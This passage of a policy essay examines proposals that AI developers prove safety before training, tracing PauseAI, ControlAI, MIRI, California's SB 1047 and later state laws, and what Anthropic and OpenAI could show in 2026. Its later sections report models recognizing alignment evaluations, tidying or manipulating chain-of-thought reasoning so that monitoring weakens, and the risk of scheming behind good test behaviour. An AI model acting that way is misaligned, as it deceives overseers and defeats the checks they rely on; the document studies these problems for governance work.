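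Two of the group's members, Da Rui and Fournes, described its reasoning in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). They wrote that the pause is "an instrument, not our end goal", and that they would support a better way to prevent a catastrophe if one emerged. They chose the pause partly because a movement needs one clear demand. They hope for a treaty that includes a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, verification, and a permanent body to enforce it.

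The scheme in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* (2025) looks more like ordinary licensing. A company would need a license from a national regulator to train a model using more than 10^25 operations. To get one, it would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. Any large developer could write such plans, so this part of the scheme might stop very little. Large data centers and applications built on a licensed model would also need licenses, but applications that did not make the model significantly more capable would be approved automatically.

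The list of prohibitions in the same document is much stricter. Nobody could develop or deploy an AI system without a safety case, which ControlAI defines as a robust argument that the system won't use "the capabilities of concern". Nobody could build superintelligence, and AI systems could not improve or develop other AI systems. If regulators read that last rule literally, it might prohibit the way companies already work, since Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. ControlAI does not mention an expected halt in the document and promises that countries could "harness the benefits of practical AI". Whether training would continue depends mostly on which safety cases the regulator would accept.

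ControlAI has since put the prohibition first. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors, and start the country toward leading negotiations on an international agreement. Miotti told The Epoch Times, in *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, that he wanted an agreement to ensure that progress on superintelligence "is halted everywhere". The Labour lawmaker Alex Sobel was due to propose the bill in September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), which adds that such bills, lacking government backing, usually have little chance of becoming law.

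The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, tried to avoid an immediate halt. Its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) observed that many people did not find PauseAI's global pause politically palatable, and asked whether the world had to pause already when AI could also do a lot of good. The Observatory wanted rules in place before a breakthrough made them urgent. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) then proposed a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold during development. The institutes would choose the threshold, which earlier proposals for international agreements had put anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Unlike Miotti and Wasil's proposal, the treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory.

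The treaty's main provision can be read in two ways. Under one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the next, governments should pause development if the institutes determine that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute cannot tell, the company apparently has to stop under the first sentence but can continue under the second. *New AI safety treaty paper out* (Barten, 2025), Otto Barten's announcement of the paper, uses the second version.

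This case would probably be common. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The treaty could halt frontier training as soon as it took effect if the institutes must be convinced that systems are safe, but if they must find danger, it is a conditional pause that might never begin.

### What the authors want from a halt

| Proposal | What it covers | What must be shown | To whom | Default without the evidence | What ends the halt | Do the authors expect a halt? |
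|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above a "danger threshold", with a moratorium above 10^24 operations | Acceptably low risk of extinction | A regulator certified by MAGIC | No training | Enough evidence below the cap; a decision by MAGIC above it | Yes above the cap; below it, they say experts do not know how to supply the evidence |
| MIRI (Barnett and Scher; Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 operations and related research | That advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe | A coalition led by the US and China | The halt continues | A proven alignment field, scientific consensus and controls on misuse, among other conditions | Yes, possibly for decades |
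| Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Superintelligence | Safety, control and public support | Not specified | The prohibition continues | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Yes, but only for superintelligence |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration (Future of Life Institute) | Superintelligence; review of some highly autonomous systems | Safety, control and public support; no test given for the review | Not specified; independent overseers for the review | The prohibition continues; not specified for the review | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Yes for superintelligence; not stated for other systems |
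| PauseAI | The most powerful general models | Guaranteed safety | An international agency | No training | Knowing how to build such models safely and keep them under democratic control | Yes, and permanently if alignment is unsolvable |
| ControlAI licensing scheme | Training above 10^25 operations; listed dangers at any size | Risk plans and a safety case | A national regulator | No license, no development | Approval of each model; no exit given for superintelligence | Not stated |
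| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Models above a threshold that the institutes set | No unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Unclear | Not specified | Only if the institutes find unacceptable risk |

MIRI's researchers and PauseAI want the halt itself, but only as a way to gain time. Barnett and Scher wrote that "the first major hurdle is buying the necessary time", after which a cautious project could take over. Some of the statement's signatories go further. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". This suggests that better evidence of safety might not change his mind.

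Miotti and Wasil wanted a moratorium at the frontier, and below it they appear to have accepted a halt as a consequence of their rule. They thought that a company should not run a dangerous experiment without evidence of safety, even though they admitted that nobody knew how to produce that evidence. Scholefield and colleagues accepted a narrower kind of pause, one that follows a bad finding about a model.

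None of these documents predicts that developers will soon be able to meet its requirement. ControlAI's licensing scheme comes closest, since it describes how companies would get and use licenses, as if regulators would grant some. The LessWrong commenter who would accept control-based safety cases also asked for something more attainable than MIRI's consensus, but didn't say when anyone would have it. Selection may partly explain the lack of optimists, because someone who expected good evidence within a year or two would have less reason to draft a treaty to stop AI development.

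MIRI and PauseAI explicitly ask for a halt, so the charge of a disguised ban does not fit their proposals. It fits ControlAI's 2025 scheme better, because the scheme otherwise looks like a normal licensing system but its list of prohibitions includes a safety-case requirement that could stop frontier training. However, ControlAI printed that list in full and openly included a ban on superintelligence, and the text alone does not show whether its authors expected ordinary frontier models to fail the safety-case requirement.

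## California's SB 1047 and the charge of a ban in disguise

SB 1047 came much closer to becoming law than any of those proposals. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Its opponents told the legislature that it would prevent companies from training frontier models at all. Legislative staff answered them in writing, so readers can compare the charge with the bill's text at several stages.

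The strongest version of the charge has four parts. The first is that no developer can meet the requirement. The second is that its supporters know this, which would make it a deliberate ban rather than a drafting mistake. The third is that small firms and developers who publish their models' weights have to stop first, because they can't afford the compliance work or can't control what other people do with a published model. The fourth is that calling the requirement a safety measure lets legislators who would never vote for an open ban support it without having to defend one.

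### From Howard's reply to later critics

Much of the argument came from *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023). Howard was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 contributors, several of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. One option was to require a license to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one.

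Howard compared a frontier model to a computer or a pen. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, so the only way to make a model safe in this sense is to keep people from using it directly and offer them a narrow service such as ChatGPT. He expected the largest companies to keep training models and using them in full, while everyone else lost access and new firms needed permission to build anything as good. In his view, this concentration of power could be more dangerous than the risks the rules were meant to reduce.

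Howard's argument depends on reading "safe" as a guarantee. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a risk assessment to decide whether a company could deploy a model without restrictions, with various safeguards, or not at all. They also warned against overregulation. A developer could never rule out all misuse, but it might meet a standard that tolerates some risk. His argument is stronger for open-weight models, because a company can't add safeguards to a model or withdraw it after publishing its weights.

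He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, and wrote that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until someone uses it. METR's later warning about the dangers of unreleased models counters this argument. Rules on use also may not be lighter. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such rules can be just as onerous and are often much more so, and that their costs still reach developers by discouraging customers.

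Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticized SB 1047, but mainly for using training computation to decide which models it covered. Their example was OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared SB 1047 with other frontier AI rules. It cited experts who said that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. These later critics thought SB 1047 was badly targeted or too burdensome, which is a milder complaint than saying that nobody could obey it.

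### What the February 2024 text required before training

The original text of Wiener's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others with similar performance. Before training such a model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications.

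The bill defined hazardous capabilities as those that would make certain harms significantly easier to cause. The main harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts trained the model further to bring it out.

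A developer could also make the determination if its model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model that already had a determination or a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. This would have helped companies some way behind the leaders, but not a company trying to build the most capable model yet.

A developer that could not make the determination was still allowed to train the model, but first had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down fully, follow government guidance and industry best practices, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. After training, the developer had to test the model and try again to make the determination.

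Two of those duties, however, could have stopped a training run. One barred the developer from training a model if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The other required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a hazardous model, or that its safeguards would prevent those harms.

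These clauses treat uncertainty differently. A developer that could not tell whether its model would be dangerous might satisfy the clause on refraining by arguing that nobody had identified an unreasonable risk, but it would have found it harder to provide reasonable assurance. If no developer could honestly provide that assurance, the protocol requirement was a de facto moratorium on models above the threshold, though only for developers subject to California law.

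The bill initially left these judgments to the developer, and no official had to approve a training run. The attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations. A court could order a model deleted, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company prepared to defend its judgment in court could therefore have gone ahead without anyone's permission.

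### The catch-22 and the first amendments

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce made the charge before the bill's first major hearing, on April 2, 2024. They argued that a developer had to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it until it had made the determination. They called this a "perpetual catch-22" that "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether." Their letter appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

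The staff replied that the bill only required a developer to find out whether it could make the determination. They thought most developers would probably be unable to make it before training, but said the bill did not require those developers to stop. Wiener had said something similar when he defended the threshold, arguing that without testing it was "impossible to rule out the chance" that the next generation of models would have hazardous capabilities.

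The critics were therefore right that few developers could make the determination in advance and that the bill's supporters knew it, but they were wrong about what would follow. The staff's answer was still incomplete, because their own summary of the bill included the clause barring training when an unreasonable risk remained. The industry groups would have had a better argument if they had asked whether anyone could satisfy that clause or provide reasonable assurance.

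Critics of the bill also called the duty to follow all relevant guidance unworkable because nobody had settled what counted as best practice, and they wanted the US AI Safety Institute to finish its standards first. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill made developers "engage in speculative fiction". Among supporters, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called the bill "very sensible", and Yoshua Bengio called it practical.

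The Future of Life Institute also supported SB 1047, a year after its open letter had asked for a pause, which might raise suspicion of a hidden motive. The changes that the staff quoted from its letter on the bill were a broader definition of hazardous capabilities and audits by the state or accredited outsiders. These changes meant closer checks on developers, which would not have stopped training unless the auditors demanded evidence that no company had.

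An amendment later that month made the determination optional. The amended bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed "require" to "authorize" and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". A company that could not qualify, or did not want to try, could accept the other duties instead. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1.

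That vote counts against the claim that a safety label lets legislators avoid the question of a ban. Seven weeks before they voted, senators had a public analysis that quoted the charge and rejected it. They may have accepted a poor answer, but the question had been raised publicly.

### June 2024: fewer limits on training, more on release

The Chamber of Commerce repeated the catch-22 argument in the Assembly, although a developer could by then train a model without using the exemption. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the argument in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), their analysis for a June 18 hearing. They agreed that it was confusing to ask a developer to assess a model that did not exist yet, and the committee proposed removing the exemption. This made the bill stricter, because every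 developer of a covered model would now have to carry out all the duties.

The committee's amendments also replaced the clause against training at an unreasonable risk with a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent such risks. But they tightened the rule on release, which had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. Staff worried that this wording only required developers to try. The new version prohibited commercial or public use outright if it posed an unreasonable risk. From 2028, a developer would also need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model.

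Staff wrote that the bill did not create a state licensing regime or ban models above a compute threshold. This was accurate, though the certificate would have given private auditors a veto over deployment. Before training, a developer still needed a protocol that provided reasonable assurance, but the text now specified that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". This version gave little support to the charge that the bill prevented all frontier training, but more to the complaint that it might keep finished models off the market.

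Open-weight developers had the strongest case for calling the bill a ban in disguise. The February text required them to be able to shut down copies and derivatives of a model, without making clear whose copies counted. In June the committee limited this requirement to models the developer controlled. But the original developer was still responsible for many models that other people had altered. These included copies that someone had trained further with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that brought a new model under the bill.

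The committee's staff doubted that any company could guarantee the safety of so many possible versions, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible." They cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 could begin to change a model's behavior. The amendments let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, revise the threshold from 2027, but did not remove the difficulty.

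The complaint about small firms weakened over time. The February text had no minimum cost, so it could have covered a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one. By June, the bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing power to train it cost more than $100 million, which excluded nearly all startups. The Chamber of Progress still objected that the bill would favor established companies because it treated models built on existing ones more leniently than new ones.

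### Reasonable care and the veto

According to an encyclopedia article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener amended the bill again in August after advice from industry, dropping the Frontier Model Division among other changes. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the final version would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to take such care caused a critical harm.

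The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care weakens the charge that the bill was a ban in disguise. A developer might be unable to give reasonable assurance because there is too little evidence about its model, whereas reasonable care depends on how the developer behaves. In tort law, where the standard comes from, a company can take reasonable care with a dangerous product it doesn't fully understand, provided it does what a prudent company would do. A prudent company might sometimes decide not to train a model at all, but a general lack of proof would no longer be enough to stop every developer.

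The bill kept a limit on what a developer could do with a finished model. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) summarizes it as prohibiting developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, if doing so posed an unreasonable risk. This would have covered much of a company's internal use. In a civil case, however, the attorney general would normally have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, so a developer that lacked evidence of safety would not automatically have lost.

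As the bill went to Newsom, Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. By then, his description fit the bill's text better than the charge of a hidden ban did.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In a passage of his message quoted by CSIS, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be "equally or even more dangerous". Industry groups had made the same point in April. This objection implies that the bill would have left too much dangerous development alone, which is almost the opposite of the charge that it would stop frontier training.

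### What became law instead

Three states have since passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, also by Wiener, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act date from 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. All three rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and none requires developers to have evidence that a model will be safe before they start training it.

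| Text | Limit on starting to train | Limit on release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Reasonable assurance, and no unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk | Where appropriate |
| SB 1047, June 2024 amendments | Reasonable assurance | No unreasonable risk | Certificate required from 2028 |
| SB 1047, final version | Safety plan and reasonable care | No unreasonable risk | Included |
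| SB 53 | No safety test to pass | No safety test to pass | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used them |
| RAISE Act, as signed | No safety test to pass | No safety test to pass | As in SB 53 |
| SB 315 | No safety test to pass | No safety test to pass | Required |

According to CSIS, an earlier version of RAISE barred developers from deploying high-risk models in New York and required outside evaluations, but the governor signed a version without either provision. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois kept its audit requirement and also placed duties on the auditors. CSIS concluded that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices had become law.

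The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers these laws inadequate. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) states that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. This is a fair description of the three state laws. Under SB 53, for example, the state does not decide whether a company's framework is good enough. An auditor in Illinois can find that a company kept its promises even if the promises were weak.

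ARI's statement applies less well outside the United States, since the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate their risks. But CSIS points out that the act describes these duties broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice.

### Whether the charge explains the retreat

The charge affected SB 1047. The determination became optional within weeks of the first hearing, and the Assembly committee quoted the catch-22 argument when it removed the exemption. By the end, Wiener had dropped the provisions that could most plausibly have stopped training. Critics can reasonably claim that their objections made the bill milder.

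The charge is less likely to explain why the bill failed or why the later laws are so much weaker. The Senate passed SB 1047 almost unanimously after hearing the charge. In the passage that CSIS quotes, the governor gave a different reason for his veto, and by then the bill no longer contained the provisions that had prompted the charge. A fear of hidden bans also does not explain why New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from RAISE, since those protections could not have prevented anyone from training or releasing a model.

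CSIS offers several explanations that fit the pattern better. It suggests that rules against deploying risky models probably failed because industry opposed them and because they were seen as too prescriptive and burdensome. After the less controversial SB 53 passed, it became a model for other states, which CSIS describes as a possible "lock-in effect". The federal government was also trying to discourage state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court.

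These explanations overlap with the charge of a disguised ban, because an executive who fears a ban will also call a bill burdensome. But companies have ordinary reasons to resist costs and liability, and they opposed audits and other duties that they could clearly have met. The charge was one of several arguments in a broader campaign against binding rules, and after 2024 it was probably more an accompaniment to the retreat than a cause of it.

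### A new proposal to require adequate safety

In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* set out how the federal government could go beyond published frameworks. Its proposed rules would cover developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and government examiners would check whether each framework met the standards and whether the company followed it. The rules would apply to internal use as well as release, and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

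Most of the plan is not an affirmative safety requirement, because a developer that met the standards would not also have to prove that its model was safe. ARI chose the areas of risk with developers' current testing abilities in mind. The government could halt dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent, so the burden of proof would be on the government.

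One provision in ARI's blueprint shifts the burden of proof to the developer. If there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment would have to stop until someone resolves it. The blueprint does not specify who may start such a dispute or how strong the evidence must be to end it. If examiners often disagreed with companies about safeguards and nobody could reliably test them, the provision could halt frontier training much more effectively than the determination in SB 1047. If developers could usually produce good evidence, it would cause only short delays.

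## What developers can show about their models in 2026

If a regulator in December 2026 demanded high assurance that a frontier model had less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would pass, judging by what they have published about their models. The 0.1% threshold is an example that Clymer and colleagues used in 2024. The companies may have better evidence in private, but a company that could prove its models safe would have strong commercial reasons to publish the proof. Both can, however, make a fairly good case on some narrower risks.

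### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has repeatedly assessed the risk that misaligned models will help to cause a catastrophe, and its estimate has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models then in use "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview, but said that it was higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors made the model significantly dangerous, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

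In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the rating to "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. That uncertainty would make an affirmative safety requirement harder for the developer to meet.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the argument for the new rating. It is 186 pages long and structured much like a safety case, with eight main claims and many subclaims. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Based on any one of these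 lines alone, the report calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

The stronger conclusion therefore depends on combining the four, but as with repeated tests, this adds little if they share a blind spot. One possible shared blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. This would weaken the alignment tests and probably much of the experience with earlier models. If a model did have hidden misalignment of this kind, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

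A regulator with a numerical limit would also have trouble using these ratings. "Low" could mean 1% to one reader and 1 in 10,000 to another, and only the second would satisfy a 0.1% limit.

Anthropic makes stronger statements about particular kinds of misuse. It described breaking its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For Fable 5.1, the version open to the general public, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Testers can attack a safeguard thousands of times and see whether it holds, so this evidence is closer to that from a drug trial than any evidence available on hidden misalignment.

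The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is more mixed. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It can no longer argue that the model is incapable of this, so its case depends on safeguards and restricted access. For novel weapons, Anthropic still argues that the model can't replace the rare experts needed, but it holds this judgment "with some uncertainty".

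### OpenAI's safety cases and Pachocki's warning

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published on September 6, the company's chief scientist wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as models improve.

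Pachocki described two main ways of training a model to behave well, both with known weaknesses. Developers can reward good behavior during training, but the model may not carry it over to new situations. They can also build on the good behavior a model learns from its original training data, but intensive training on difficult goals may teach the model to bend its reasoning to suit them. Since there is no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, he thinks the ability to check the results may matter more than the training methods.

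OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reported that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which may lead them to tidy up the reasoning they write. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

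Pachocki was judging the pace of future scaling, and he did not call current models unfit for use. He wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that powerful models were needed to defend against dangerous ones. His view of other laboratories deserves less weight than his view of OpenAI, whose internal results he can see. But he was admitting that his own company lacked the evidence a strict rule on training would require, and in the same essay he asked for "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development.

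Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

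OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards that such a case would draw on. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. Much of this is a control argument, which may well be the most promising kind for now, but it depends partly on the monitoring that Pachocki says is getting less reliable.

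OpenAI also sets its own standard of proof. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a highly capable model, and the company's leadership decides whether to accept the safety team's advice. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI could therefore judge those safeguards sufficient when an outside regulator might not.

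### Evidence that comes only from use

Some of the best evidence about a model comes from letting people use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a small number of staff used a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring, and restored limited access. The company took this as support for releasing models in stages.

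It also exposes a difficulty for affirmative safety requirements. Before the trial, OpenAI could have presented a safety case based on tests that missed these failures, and a regulator might have accepted it. If the regulator had refused to allow even limited use by staff, OpenAI might not have discovered what was wrong with the tests.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer seeking approval before release could not offer that evidence, although a regulator could allow a small trial first, as drug regulators do.

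### How far outsiders can trust the tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* stated that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. One of the recent incidents it cited happened during AISI's own testing.

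In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This leaves testers very few cases without that suspicion for comparison, so a developer will struggle to show that a dangerous model would not pass by behaving well only when it expects a test. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, and if the model had the same suspicion during ordinary work, its good behavior in tests might carry over.

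Monitoring could compensate for weak tests, but it is getting harder too. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that people's ability to audit and monitor AI systems was likely to erode without effective intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) then used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. It found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. This agrees with what Pachocki reported from inside OpenAI.

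A regulator would also need to know how thoroughly outsiders had checked a company's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information and assess the company's risks more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels three and four are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

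Most outside assessments don't go very deep. Brundage and colleagues write that these assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. When a company grants deeper access, it is usually under a private contract, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but METR's experience supports their description. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, METR did not change its conclusions, and METR expects different terms in future.

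The assurance levels describe how far to trust an audit, but a model can be dangerous even if the audit is excellent. An auditor at the fourth level might confirm that Anthropic had reported every test honestly and still be unable to tell whether the model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, predicted much of this in early 2025. He gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if, within four years, they built AI that could outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He used "high assurance" to mean roughly a total existential risk below 0.25% over a company's lifetime.

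His first reason was security. To make such a case, a developer would have to show that even the most capable governments could not steal the model, which he thought no company was likely to manage in time. His second was scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. He saw about a 15% chance that all the evidence would turn out favorably, and thought such evidence might lower his estimate of scheming to around 3%. The developer would then need another argument to cut the risk by a factor of about 12. A control argument might cut it by a factor of 10, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that this would be too burdensome to achieve.

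He also considered whether earlier AI systems could do the missing safety research. On optimistic assumptions, they might add the equivalent of six years of work, but five of those years would come from systems so capable that they would need a strong safety case themselves.

Greenblatt pointed out that having an 80% chance of being safe may be much easier than being very confident of safety in 80% of possible situations. If so, a strict requirement could stop many models that would have been harmless.

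The forecast is still untested because its condition has not been met. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 was still much less capable than its human researchers and engineers. But AISI's results support his argument that behavioral tests would struggle to rule out scheming, and Anthropic's ratings have moved in the direction he would have expected. OpenAI's description of safety cases as an aspiration is also consistent with his view.

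Greenblatt was too pessimistic about companies' willingness to slow down. He wrote that few had officially said that slowing down for safety might ever be good, but Pachocki now hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. However, Greenblatt did expect companies to accept short delays, and doubted only that one would stop for years while its competitors continued.

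### Which standards a developer could meet now

| What the developer must show | Could a leading developer show it in December 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It has published a safety framework and follows it | Yes | This depends on the company's conduct, which auditors can check |
| The risk of a named misuse, such as cyberattacks by ordinary users, is low | Probably, if the model has strong safeguards | Testers can attack the safeguards repeatedly |
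| The model cannot replace the experts needed for novel biological weapons | Uncertain | Anthropic still argues this, with some uncertainty |
| Reasonable assurance that misalignment in a current model will not cause a catastrophe | Disputed | Anthropic rates the risk as low, but tests and monitoring are becoming less reliable |
| High assurance that the total chance of catastrophe is below 0.1% | No | The evidence is too weak to support so strict a limit |
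| A guarantee of safety | No | AISI says developers cannot yet give one |

Reasonable assurance, the standard in the original version of California's SB 1047, is the hardest of these to judge. A company could cite its risk report and METR's broad agreement about an earlier model, while a skeptical regulator could cite the 96% finding and the company's own list of limitations. Since both would be using much the same evidence, the result would depend largely on who ran the agency. METR has also disputed part of Anthropic's case on automated AI research, partly because Anthropic did not address the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

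All these answers are for models that already exist, but a rule on training would require answers about the next one. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's approach in August, with smaller runs before the largest one, would give a regulator results to examine at each step. Those results could support approving a modest increase in scale, but the larger the jump, the less they would reveal about the resulting model.

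## Company promises to stop training without adequate safeguards

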